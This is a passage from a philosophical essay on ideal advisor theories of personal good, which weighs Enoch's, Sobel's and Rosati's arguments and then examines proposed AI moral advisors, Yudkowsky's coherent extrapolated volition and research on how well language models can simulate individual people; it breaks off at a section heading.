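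He compares this with a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this double-blind and without knowing which flavour will win, so their reason for improving her conditions has nothing to do with steering her towards a flavour they already think she should prefer.

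The organizers might seem to be choosing conditions to suit a result when they leave out how the ice cream tastes with toothpaste, but they leave it out because they want to find out what eating each flavour would be like for her. If she always brushed her teeth just before dessert, an accurate test would include the toothpaste. We can therefore use Sobel's reason for idealizing to decide which improvements to make, which we could not do with a merely ad hoc reason.

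Someone might also object that the test does track something, since it just discovers a preference the taster already had. Sobel can accept this, because Enoch's argument requires a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, and which flavour someone likes best depends on what they desire.

Sobel still has to explain why informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones. He argues that a misinformed desire is, in one sense, not a desire for the actual option at all. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her desire is "for the option as it is falsely imagined to be", and marrying him will not give her that. If people benefit from getting what they want, it makes sense to check whether an option is what they want. It seems a desire theorist can give this reason without relying on her opponents' views.

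He also disputes Enoch's claim about where a desire theorist should begin. People don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. It would be very odd for a traveller to refuse local people's advice about restaurants on the grounds that it might give him desires that weren't really his. And a person's actual desires don't always belong to her in the way Enoch needs. Enoch won't let desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, or only desires a person identifies with, unless they can justify the restriction. But then the starting point must include every desire a person has, even those she disowns. An addict who hates his craving is more alienated from it than from a desire he would gain by learning about a restaurant.

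### How far the reply reaches

Sobel's reply works well for information and vividness, but less well for the other improvements philosophers have built into the ideal self. The angry squash player may know exactly what hitting his opponent in the face would be like, and might even forecast the regret. He lacks calm, and the need for an accurate forecast doesn't explain why a calm man's desires should count for more than a furious man's. Harsanyi's requirement that the person be in a state of mind suited to rational choice therefore needs some other defence. Sobel mentions a broader one, that desires formed with complete and accurate information are more rational, but he sets it aside because it fits the actual theories less well. Williams, for example, asked only for the removal of false beliefs, and Lewis only for accurate powers of imagination.

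The reply is also better at explaining why some of a person's desires don't count than why desires he lacks should count. It explains well why the marriage wouldn't benefit the woman who wants it. The pineapple case is different, because the man who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, accurate or otherwise. Sobel can say only that the man would want it if he knew what it was like. Sobel thinks this is enough of a connection, and he compares it with a parent urging a child to try a food because she might like it. That is reasonable for pineapple, but it relies on our intuition that the fruit suits the man and no longer on the idea of checking whether he is getting what he wants.

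Kauppinen observes in *Fittingness and Idealization* that Sobel's reasoning applies only to personal good, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain moral or aesthetic value by the responses of an ideal judge. Kauppinen proposes a more general reason, which he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate responses get into trouble by their own standards. They end up with bad health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage or a community where nobody trusts anyone. So they learn to discount some responses and defer to others, and different kinds of trouble call for different corrections. An impartial spectator helps people with competing aims get along, and a practised critic helps them avoid boredom. People need more information and more coherent desires to avoid frustrating their own long-term interests, and taking these improvements to the limit gives an ideal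 advisor. Kauppinen argues that someone can have all these reasons to correct her responses without assuming that there are independent truths about value to discover.

Kauppinen's reply covers more of what goes into an ideal self than Sobel's does. Anger causes trouble, so the reply explains why the squash player should listen to a calmer version of himself. But at least for personal good, it may turn the advisor back into a tracker. If the trouble is that a person isn't getting what she wants in the long run, then the standard is her own future satisfaction, and the ideal advisor is just very good at working out how to meet it. Enoch could say that Kauppinen has given an excellent reason to consult an ideal advisor without giving any reason to think that the advisor's verdict makes things good.

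### Doing without the ideal self

Some philosophers respond to Enoch by questioning how much idealization a desire theory needs. Dorsey argues that both sides of the debate have overlooked the different roles that idealization can play. It can be part of the link between what a person values and what is good for her, or part of the account of what it is to value something. Dorsey thinks the link should involve only what people actually value, so it isn't enough that an improved version of a person would value something. But valuing something takes more than desiring it. The desire must also be one that would survive full consideration of what the thing might be like, and it must fit with the person's other attitudes once she has made them minimally coherent.

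On this view, the man who reaches for the glass of petrol wants to drink from it but doesn't value doing so. This answers Enoch neatly, because the idealization now helps to describe a state that the actual person is in. But the view can't account for the pineapple case, since someone with no desire for pineapple has nothing that could survive consideration. The account of valuing can also seem too strict. Suppose a woman has built her life around a religion that she would abandon if she knew all the facts about its origins. The account implies that she has never valued it, which is hard to believe. Dorsey could reply that she valued the friendship and sense of purpose that came with it. This is plausible for some believers, but saying it of others would be rather condescending.

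Eden Lin goes further. In "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize", which he summarizes in *Philosopher Spotlight* (Lin 2021), he argues that subjectivists needn't say that the attitudes that matter are those people would have if fully informed or fully rational. If he is right, a desire theorist can escape Enoch's dilemma by taking the first option. Heathwood's treatment of the cherry pie shows how this might work, since it explains why the pie is bad for the man overall by appealing only to his actual desires.

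Desires that people form under oppression are a harder test. Someone who has had few opportunities may stop wanting what she cannot get, and it would be grim to conclude that she is doing well because she has the little she still wants. Philosophers often give this as a reason to idealize. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues instead that it is a mistake to use idealized conditions to erase or replace such a person's desires, and that a theory of actual desires can still explain why her well-being should not be limited to fulfilling them. The first claim is partly right, because treating her present desires as if they counted for nothing would be a strange way to take her side. But a theory of actual desires leaves less room for her to be wrong about what to want, and that possibility is part of what attracts Joe Carlsmith to idealization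 in *On the limits of idealized values*.

Lin's answer would protect desire theories, but the ideal advisor's verdicts would no longer make things good. If people's actual desires determine what is good for them, a fully informed self would still be worth consulting, but only because she would know which choices would satisfy those desires. Lin himself rejects the view that well-being depends entirely on people's favourable attitudes, because he thinks nearly all versions have implausible implications about newborn infants. He leans towards an objective list of goods, though he expects it to include something like satisfying desires or achieving goals. On that view too, an ideal self's verdicts could only be evidence of what is good.

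So Enoch has not shown that idealization is pointless for a desire theorist, because Sobel gives a good reason for part of it. But it remains doubtful that any single reason justifies giving Lonnie-Plus vast knowledge, steady reasoning and freedom from error, if his wants are what make things good for Lonnie.

### Definitions and procedures

We can use an ideal advisor as a source of evidence without settling this dispute. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (posting as crazy88) made this point in the LessWrong post that contains the bleach example. Ideal advisor theorists usually want to say what it is for something to be good for a person, which Muehlhauser and Williamson call a linguistic or metaphysical task. They contrast this with the epistemic role of personal CEV, which is to help an AI find out what is of value to someone. Personal CEV is the one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal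 that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that a definition of the good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a procedure for finding out what is good only has to be reasonably accurate. A thermometer that gives false readings below minus forty degrees is still useful in most kitchens, but a definition of temperature that failed below minus forty would be false. Similarly, a single pair of lives that no ideal self could compare might refute a theory of personal good, even though an AI that used the theory as a guide might never meet a person who had to choose between them.

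This does not make the procedure easier to defend in every respect. According to the paper, some objections might apply to the procedure that don't apply to the theory. One is that people may be unable to carry it out. If Railton is right, what Lonnie-Plus would want determines Lonnie's good even if nobody could ever discover it, but an AI designer needs a procedure that people can carry out.

Yudkowsky explains why in a comment below the post. Suppose a programmer wants to build a chess program, and a philosophy student tells her that it should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that will not later turn out to be bad. This is true but doesn't help her. She needs a test that a computer can apply to a position to tell whether it is a win. With that test, the program could in principle search every continuation and play perfect chess. Because she then knows what perfect play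 would be, she can start trying to approximate it.

Yudkowsky thinks ideal advisor theories appeal to AI designers because they seem to offer something similar for human values. The AI would first build a model that predicts a person's decisions. If someone thinks a glass of bleach is water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. The AI would then try to separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The revised model would predict that she chooses water. He admits that a realistic model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting coherent advice from it would not be simple. The mistake in her thinking is obvious, but it is much harder to tell which part of a man's thinking is mistaken when he wants to be a monk partly because of what he believes about God and partly because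 he likes quiet.

The epistemic role also removes Enoch's difficulty. Someone who wants an AI to find out what is good for people can justify improving its information and reasoning on the natural ground that it will then make fewer mistakes.

### What an AI advisor could be reliable about

Hardly anyone claims that an AI's word makes something good, though there are small exceptions. If two flatmates agree to let an AI decide who cleans the kitchen, its decision can make it fair that one of them does the cleaning, but only because they agreed. Even on a value-making theory, the desires that count belong to the person's ideal self, not to an AI that models that self. An AI that models Lonnie-Plus only estimates what he would want, and the estimate can be wrong.

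An AI advisor therefore needs some evidence that its answers are usually correct, as any other instrument or expert does. That evidence must show that it is reliable about whatever it is meant to report, which might be a person's actual values, the wants she would have if idealized, or moral facts that don't depend on her at all.

Suppose Hume's Sensible Knave asks an AI advisor whether he should break a promise when nobody will find out. If the advisor reports his actual values, the answer is yes. If it reports what he would want with full information, the answer may still be yes, since Railton allows that the Knave could fully understand what injustice is and not care. If it reports independent moral facts, and there are any, the answer is presumably no. If the Knave had followed the AI's advice about jobs and restaurants for years and been delighted with the results, he would have good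 evidence that it understands what he wants, but almost no evidence about whether to trust its moral judgement.

Actual values are the easiest of these to check. The person can say when the AI has misdescribed her, and her choices provide further evidence, although people sometimes misunderstand themselves. But an advisor that knew only what she wanted would have limited use. It might recommend milk to Lonnie because he craves it, without knowing whether milk would be good for him.

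Claims about idealized wants can be tested in small steps. An AI could predict that Lonnie will stop wanting milk once he learns that he is dehydrated, and someone could then tell him and see whether he does. Predictions about Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, can't be tested this way because nobody has ever met a fully informed person. Later satisfaction is also weaker evidence for a prediction than it looks, because the prediction may have helped cause it. An advisor that keeps telling a man he would love opera may eventually get him to love it.

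Moral facts are the hardest case, since there is no agreed set of answers to compare with the AI's. One could compare its verdicts with those of thoughtful people, but agreement would mainly show that it predicts their opinions well. Agreement would be evidence about morality only to the extent that those people are reliable. One could also test the AI for some of the qualities Firth gave his ideal observer, such as knowledge of the non-moral facts and consistency across cases. An AI that failed these tests would be a poor moral advisor, but two AIs could pass all of them and still disagree about the Knave's promise.

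In ordinary use, an advisor's answer to the Knave would probably begin with "you should" or "you shouldn't", which could express any of the three kinds of report. Unless he knows which kind he is getting, he cannot tell what evidence would support it.

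## AI systems proposed for the advisor's role

Most philosophers who design AI advisors base them on the user's own values rather than have them report independent moral facts. They do so because people disagree about morality, and because it is hard to see why anyone would consult a utilitarian machine unless they already leaned toward utilitarianism. The designs differ in how the system learns what the user values, how it derives a verdict from those values, and whether it gives the user a verdict at all.

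### An observer that takes instructions

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup. She doesn't know whether the material is recyclable or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin, so she often picks the wrong one. Her values are sound, but she lacks facts and the time to collect them. Larger failures can have similar causes. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. People react more strongly to a sudden outbreak than to a slow, familiar disease, so they apply their principles about liberty unevenly.

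The artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would use moral criteria supplied by the user, such as a concern for animals or fair wages, and facts the software gathers about her surroundings. Many people have no moral theory to enter. They could answer questions about particular cases, from which the software would work out rules, or choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had programmed.

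The procedure works like a restaurant app that compares nearby places with what the user asked for, except that some of the criteria are moral. A strict utilitarian's advisor would calculate only the expected utility of each option, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Another user's advisor might weigh that figure against religious rules. The advisor then recommends an option and may rank the others by how well they meet the user's standards.

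Giubilini and Savulescu compare this device with Firth's ideal observer, the impartial judge whose reactions fix what is right:

| Firth's condition | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Gathers only the facts that the user's principles make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Uses far more information at once than a person can, within that selection |
| Disinterested | Keeps this condition, unless the user instructs it to favour someone |
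| Dispassionate | Keeps this condition, though it may advise the user that anger or compassion is appropriate |
| Consistent | Keeps this condition: the same criteria and the same facts yield the same advice |
| Otherwise normal | Drops this condition for the software, since only the user and the software together could count as normal |

The change to omniscience has the largest consequences. Firth could not specify which facts are morally relevant for his observer, because that would have built a moral view into his definition of morality. A working device cannot gather every fact, so it needs some test of relevance, and the user's principles provide one. Every recommendation is therefore conditional. "You ought to go to that restaurant" is short for "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to go to that restaurant". Firth wanted verdicts that did not depend on anyone's particular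 outlook.

This makes the device more like Lonnie-Plus, whose advice also depends on whom he is advising. But it idealizes only part of the person, since it adds facts without changing the person's principles. Suppose a man refuses to buy goods from a country because he wrongly believes that its factories employ children. The device can correct him if he tells it to avoid child labour, but if he tells it to avoid goods from that country, it will help him act on his mistake. So the quality of the advice depends on whether he has entered what he ultimately cares about or something he cares about only because of a false belief, and he may not know which.

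Giubilini and Savulescu expect unwelcome advice to lead users to revise some of their principles. If a man sets up his advisor as a utilitarian, it may recommend that he give away half his income. He might decide to give a third instead, or he might conclude that he was never really a utilitarian and adopt a milder principle, such as helping others whenever it requires little sacrifice. The advisor could also suggest other values or tell him what people he admires chose in similar situations. Giubilini and Savulescu even hope that it might ideally become a persuader.

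They also recognize that the device would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. Hume's Sensible Knave could enter his own principles and receive good advice on how to cheat. They therefore want a panel of moral experts to install "moral filters", so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, for example. They think it is tolerable for the filters to block good advice in rare cases, such as when someone has to steal food to save a life, if users know this can happen. They defend the filters on political grounds, since liberal societies already enforce a few basic rules on people who don't accept them, without first settling whether morality is objective. This seems reasonable, but it means that the advice no longer comes entirely from the user's own values. The filters would also have to be fairly coarse. Advice telling the Knave to break a promise might well get through,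 because people have good reasons to break promises much more often than they have good reasons to kill.

### A model built from the user's past

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues 2024), Savulescu, Giubilini and three co-authors object that this design, which the two had proposed earlier, relies on a fixed set of values that the user has to know and state. People often discover what they value only by choosing, and their choices then change what they value. For example, an environmentalist might be devoted to her family, who live a long flight away. She could enter both commitments into the artificial moral advisor, but she might not know how to rank them until she had to decide whether to fly.

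Their alternative, iSAGE, would infer her values from her past. It would be an existing language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on text she selects, so that its answers reflect her in particular. This text could include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. She could add records of her behaviour from her calendar, email, bank account or fitness tracker. In its simplest form, the output would be a statement that the kind of person who made her past choices puts some values above others, and would therefore probably choose one option over another. The system would also give its level of confidence and the factors it had relied on, so that she could judge whether to accept the description.

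Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user named Alex, who cares about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday. Then she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE could detect that her visits were becoming rarer and suggest a video call before her next trip. It could also report that her behavior over the past year had shifted from family toward career and success. People tend to remember their own choices favorably, so Alex might not have noticed this shift.

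A statement about what someone like her would probably do is a prediction, and a prediction can be very poor advice. If the angry squash player has a long history of hitting people after a defeat, a model trained on his past may correctly predict that he will do it again. Giubilini and colleagues could answer that iSAGE would also point out the gap between his conduct and his professed values. That is more useful, but the system then has two conflicting kinds of evidence about him, and fine-tuning does not determine which of them represents what he really values. Giubilini and colleagues let Alex decide whether to slow the change in her character or welcome it. This respects her authority over her own life, but it also means that the system gives her a description when she most needs advice.

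Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how well language models can give people the self-knowledge or moral guidance that iSAGE is meant to provide. They also call their idea of forecasting a user's future values highly speculative.

### The person she hopes to become

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personalized AI advisor that aims to move the user closer to her "aspirational self", the person she wishes to be. Its inputs are much the same as those of iSAGE. It uses what the user reports about herself in interviews and questionnaires, and possibly data about her behaviour. Lang recommends using both, because people can be wrong about themselves and data can be hard to interpret. The system uses these inputs to build one model of the user as she is now and another of her aspirational self, and both models can change as she does.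 When she asks a question, the system compares the two models and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them.

As Lang describes it, the system's output is the advice she would give herself if she were more like the person she wishes she were, rather than a judgment about what is right or good as such. This is close to the advice model, and it can give the squash player suitable advice. Even if he aspires to be a gracious loser, a system with a good model of his present temper should recommend leaving the court, because trying to shake hands would widen the gap between him and that ideal.

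However, an aspirational self is the user's own picture of a better self, formed with whatever knowledge she has, so it is not fully informed. Suppose Lonnie wishes he were a hardy traveller who never asks a pharmacist for help. His aspirational self would push him towards the wrong choice, whereas Lonnie-Plus would see that the aspiration was foolish. Lang admits that an aspirational self may be romanticized or contradictory, so he wants the system and the user to reason together. If the user suddenly reports a change in her values without explaining it, the system should ask for reasons before it revises its models, and she can demand reasons from the system too.

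In Lang's own example, a guest asks her advisor whether to eat a meat dish that her generous host has offered her. Suppose that her aspirational self is a strict vegetarian and that, according to the model of her present self, she gives in whenever a host looks hurt. Simply telling her to refuse may be less useful than helping her do so gracefully. The system might suggest that she praise the rice and vegetables, take a large helping of those, and tell the host about her diet before he cooks tomorrow. In another version of Lang's case, she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she eats. Since the host has already gone to some trouble to cook the meat for her, the same system might suggest that she eat it and decide in advance what to do next time. The advice differs only because her aspirations are different in the two versions.

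Suppose she replies that this vegetarian self has nothing to do with her. The system may have misread her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be disowning an ideal because the food smells good. Deciding which explanation is correct is part of what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, the difficulty of knowing which version of a person should guide an advisor.

### Questions in place of recommendations

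Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think that the kind of advisor Giubilini and Savulescu propose leaves the user with too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she can only accept or reject its recommendations, and she need not understand how they follow from those values. If the advisor stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it.

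Their own system would start with her answer instead of its own. The main input is a moral judgement that she has already made, along with her reasons for it. The system also draws on databases about science, language and logic, on the views of experts in ethics, and on sensors that monitor her body and surroundings. Its procedure is to test her judgement in several ways:

- whether it depends on factual claims that the evidence contradicts;
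- whether she is using an important word, such as "person" or "guilt", in an unclear sense;
- whether her conclusion follows from her reasons, and whether her reasons fit with her other judgements;
- how it compares with the main positions in ethical theory and with common opinion;
- whether she is too tired, hungry or hot to think well.

The system's output is mainly questions. Lara and Deckers give the examples "What makes you think that?" and "Is this your last reason?" The user starts the exchange and makes the final decision, and the system gives practical advice only on how to carry out that decision.

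If the guest from Lang's example consulted this assistant, it would not tell her whether to eat the meat, and it would have no model of a better self to compare her with. She would have to give her own answer first. If she said she should eat it because refusing would insult her host, the assistant might ask how she knows he would feel insulted, and whether she means hurt or only surprised. If she had mentioned refusing her aunt's roast last month, saying that killing animals is wrong, it might ask why that reason does not apply now. It might also point out that she hasn't eaten since morning. She might then decide to decline, and the assistant would help her find a polite way to say so. Or she might decide to eat the meat because kindness to a stranger matters more to her than consistency about meat.

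Either way the decision is hers, and she understands it better than she would have understood a recommendation. But the host is waiting with the dish, so she has to answer soon. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor for people who have no time to think. The Socratic assistant requires more thought from them, so it seems better suited to the evening before the visit.

Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) develops the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI. The program would judge the user's reasoning but not whether her conclusion was morally right, and it could learn from experience which ways of questioning work. For instance, it might learn that following a confused argument to its end teaches more than correcting it at once. Lara also requires the program to help the user imagine how other people think and feel, without requiring her to care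 about them. He claims that SocrAI would be neutral about substantive values and committed only to standards of good reasoning.

Probably no questioner could be so neutral. Lang asks what would determine which objections a Socratic system raised. The demand for consistency raises a similar doubt. In arguing that computers cannot make moral judgements, Lara and Deckers point out that someone could reject "it is good to be consistent" without contradicting herself. Yet their assistant would press users to find a single criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. A user who believes there are several values that no rule can rank would feel pushed towards a particular kind of moral theory. The bias may be mild and even beneficial, but she should know about it.

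The Socratic assistant tries to improve the user a little and then leaves the verdict to her, whereas the other designs try to find out what an improved version of her would want. This makes it more like Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy than like Lonnie-Plus. As with cognitive psychotherapy, the user can benefit only from what she is able to take in.

### A system that acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give an AI much more power than any of these designs. It is a proposal for what to do with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which would act on its conclusions instead of offering them as advice. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, introduces the idea with an example in which a friend asks you for orange juice. You extrapolate her volition when you bring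 her lemonade instead, because you expect that she would want it if she knew the refrigerator had lemonade but no orange juice.

CEV takes into account everyone now alive, including small children and people who have never heard of AI. It works out what each of them would want the AI to do if they knew what it knew, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. The AI then acts only where these extrapolated wants agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be destroyed by an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips, while preferences about pizza toppings would probably still vary. The AI should then prevent the destruction but not interfere with people's choice of toppings. A small group with a strong preference can outweigh a large group that hardly cares. Arbital suggests that vegans could protect animals in this way, because most people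 would gain little from hurting animals.

CEV idealizes people about as thoroughly as Railton does, and is based on what their idealized selves would want done for their actual selves. Everyone has an ideal advisor, in effect, and the AI carries out whatever the advisors agree on. But Lonnie could ignore an advisor who recommends clear fluids more easily than a superintelligence that had decided to put water in his glass. The extrapolated Lonnie might well want people to be free to make their own mistakes, in which case the AI would let him drink his milk. But the procedure would determine whether he had that freedom, and the actual Lonnie would have no chance to object.

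Yudkowsky does not recommend trying this with the first advanced AI, and Arbital describes several possible safeguards. One person might inspect the planned outcome and answer only "proceed" or "stop", which would limit the builders' temptation to rewrite it to their own taste. Another safeguard addresses the possibility that most people, even after extrapolation, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The system would extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let the result veto the outcome for humanity as a whole. After a veto, it would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. These precautions are hard to justify unless someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still be cruel, as Railton accepted the Knave could be.

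### How well a model can know one person

Both iSAGE and Lang's advisor would need an accurate model of one person, and CEV would need billions of them. Giubilini and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dong and others, in which language models judged users' preferences from descriptions of the users. The models were right more than 80% of the time when they reported high confidence. Lang mentions DigiDan, a language model trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and reports that Dennett's readers could not reliably tell its answers from his. But Dennett left far more writing than most users could provide. Passing for someone is also easier than predicting him, because an answer can sound exactly like Dennett and still be one he would have rejected.

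The usual reference point for prediction is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited more than 1,000 people in the United States, who were interviewed by an AI and completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers used this material to build a separate simulation of each person, then compared the simulations' responses with the participants' own answers and behaviour. They also screened the survey questions for overlap with the interview, because a simulation could answer an overlapping question by repeating an opinion the participant had already voiced. Participants repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

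*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how simulated adults evaluate Canada's AI strategy, reports that agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The survey is a long-running American survey of attitudes. The 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so if a participant gave the same answer on both occasions to 80 questions out of 100, an agent that met this standard would match 68 of her 100 answers. That is impressive for a single interview, and the language models of 2024 were weaker than today's, but an advisor with this accuracy would still be wrong about her on roughly one question in three.

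The ratio does not show how much the system has learned about the individual. If nine people in ten answer a question the same way, a model that knows nothing about a particular participant can be right nine times in ten. A good test therefore compares the system with one that has cruder information. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) does this for attitudes to retirement. It compares real participants' answers with those of agents that have only demographic information and agents anchored in survey answers. If an advisor could do no better than the demographic agents, its advice to a woman would be suited to people of her age and background rather than to her individually.

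Success at predicting how populations answer is even less relevant to a personal advisor. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no interviews or individual training records. On 400 items from the families of opinion surveys it had trained on, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, with half credit when its answer did not change. On new questions, its predictions differed from the real distribution of answers by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fewer than five answers in a hundred would have to change to make them match. But a model could predict perfectly that 70 guests in 100 would eat the host's meat dish without being able to predict whether a particular guest would. Conversely, *Conditional Endorsement* notes that agents based on census data sometimes acted inconsistently with the demographic profiles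 researchers had given them.

Even perfect prediction of this kind would concern only the actual self. A perfect model of Lonnie would predict that he orders milk, but an advisor would still need another method to work out what he would want if he knew more.

### Three differences from the ideal self

Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with more information, whereas iSAGE would be a language model with information about Lonnie, however closely its answers resembled his. None of these systems is a version of the person it serves, so a system can misrepresent her by giving too much weight to the records it happens to have. For some purposes this difference hardly matters, as Sušnik's point about neutral observers suggests, and it may even help. An AI can predict its user's choices without predicting its own, so it avoids Baker's puzzle about the all-knowing advisor. But a theorist who wants a person's good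 to depend on her own responses cannot simply substitute a machine's responses.

The AI's verdict also does not make anything good. If Lang's advisor recommends refusing the meat, the recommendation can fail even by Lang's standard, because the vegetarian in the model may not be anyone the guest hopes to become. CEV's verdict does not make anything good either, although the theory behind it nearly equates what is right for a person with whatever her extrapolated volition wants. The AI only calculates what that volition is, and Arbital treats the calculation as fallible. For example, if the AI found that people had no shared wish even to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making AI, the builders should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

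Finally, a real advisor speaks to the person it advises, and what it tells her can change her. Lang worries that someone who thinks the system knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and come to fit it. He thinks the risk is greatest for users who are isolated or easily impressed and who consult the system constantly. He suggests that the system use only plain text and factual claims unless the user chooses otherwise. But she can also correct a real advisor, which she can't do with a hypothetical self, and a good system would learn from her corrections. True descriptions can do harm too. Giubilini and colleagues imagine a man who thinks of himself as an environmentalist until iSAGE shows him how far he has fallen short, and he gives up on the cause. His ideal self could reach the same conclusion without discouraging him, because he would never hear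 it.

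## The objection that the ideal self is alien to the actual self

Rosati argues that the changes that make an ideal self well informed may also make her so different from the actual person that the actual person doesn't care what she wants. The ideal self would then lose the one clear advantage she seems to have over any machine, which is that she is a version of the person she advises.

Norlin illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Suppose she has no empathy, so she can see that a friend has gone quiet but feels none of his discomfort. Her ideal self must fully understand what this habit does to her friends, which requires the empathy she lacks. With that empathy, her ideal self minds hurting people and wants the actual woman to keep her criticisms to herself. This may not motivate the actual woman at all. Someone who hates chocolate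 has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

Rosati's reasoning has six steps:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about, or would care about under ordinary good conditions.
2. To appreciate all her options fully, her ideal self needs capacities, especially emotional ones, that she may lack.
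3. Someone who gains such capacities may come to care about different things.
4. So the ideal self may want things for the actual person that leave her cold, and the actual person may not care that her ideal self wants them, even under ordinary good conditions.
5. In that case the ideal self's wants have no authority over her.
6. So a theory that equates her good with those wants is false.

The first premise is internalism about personal good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge the success of someone's life should not be completely alien to her own. People who hold this view often complain that objective theories of well-being impose ends on a person from outside. Rosati makes the same complaint about full-information theories, except that here the person's own ideal self imposes the ends.

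The third premise is plausible even when the only new capacity is knowledge. Murphy quotes Sobel's 1994 remark that the limitations these theories remove play "a fundamental role" in shaping how people value things. A woman may treasure an evening with an old friend partly because she doesn't know how many more there will be. A version of her who knew the exact number might treasure it more or find it unbearable.

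### How far the advice model helps

The comparison with the chocolate-hater is weaker than it looks, at least against Railton. His advisor recommends what she would want her actual self to choose, not what she would enjoy herself. An ideal self who was obsessed with chocolate but knew that her actual self hated it would want her actual self to order the lemon tart.

The tactless woman is a harder case. Railton's formula concerns what the ideal self would want the actual self to want, and only the second want adjusts to the actual person. The ideal self can allow for the fact that the actual woman enjoys making her remarks and will never feel guilty about them. But she still has to use her own empathetic feelings to weigh that enjoyment against having friends who feel at ease. She may conclude that tact would be worth the lost fun, and the actual woman can reply that the ideal self thinks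 so because she is empathetic.

Murphy compares Rosati's objection with a familiar complaint about Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin questioned whether the decisions of such imaginary people bind actual ones. A man who would have sold his house last Monday, had anyone asked, does not have to hand over the keys today. Similarly, it isn't obvious why the tactless woman should go along with what she would have wanted if she had been someone with more empathy. The parallel is imperfect because a promise binds only if it is actually made, whereas milk can be bad for Lonnie without his agreement. Murphy treats such worries as a reason to look at other theories, not as decisive.

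### Information that only puts people off

Ordinary experience supports the full-information theorists' claim that learning more improves what people want. Loeb, for example, says he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would also be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

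The philosopher Allan Gibbard worried that vivid information can also change people's desires without improving them, because some facts merely make things unappealing. A woman who loves long dinners with her friends might never want to eat in company again if she pictured in detail what was happening inside everyone's stomach. It would be strange to conclude that these dinners had never been good for her.

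Brandt's version of the theory seems to imply this. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes a patient in Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy who pictures the facts "repeatedly and vividly", including every fact that would have a specific effect on her desires. The facts about digestion would have such an effect on this woman's desire for company at dinner, so that desire would fail Brandt's test.

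Railton's theory can handle this case better, because an ideal self who felt queasy about digestion could still want her actual self, who won't be thinking about stomachs, to go out and enjoy the evening. But nothing in Railton's definition stops the queasiness from also affecting what she wants for her actual self. She might find eating so repulsive that she wanted no version of herself to do it in public. Surgeons know far more about digestion than most people and presumably still go to dinner parties, so perhaps the disgust would wear off as the knowledge became familiar. That is a guess about psychology, though, and may be wrong about someone unusually squeamish.

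Loeb's examples differ from the dinner. Loeb wanted something to quench his thirst and learned that the glass didn't contain it. The woman wanted an evening with her friends, and the facts about digestion didn't show that she was wrong about the evening. A theorist might therefore discount changes of desire that come from mere disgust. But he would then need a way to tell when a fact has shown a person something about an option and when it has only affected her. He can't say that a fact shows her something when it reveals what is good about the option, because he is trying to define what is good.

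Sobel's idea of an accurate forecast partly answers this objection. An advisor who pictures a dinner mainly in terms of the diners' stomachs forecasts poorly what the evening would be like for the person she advises. But an advisor who forecasts accurately would keep many true facts at the back of her mind, so she would no longer grasp everything as vividly as Railton requires.

### Galaxy Joe

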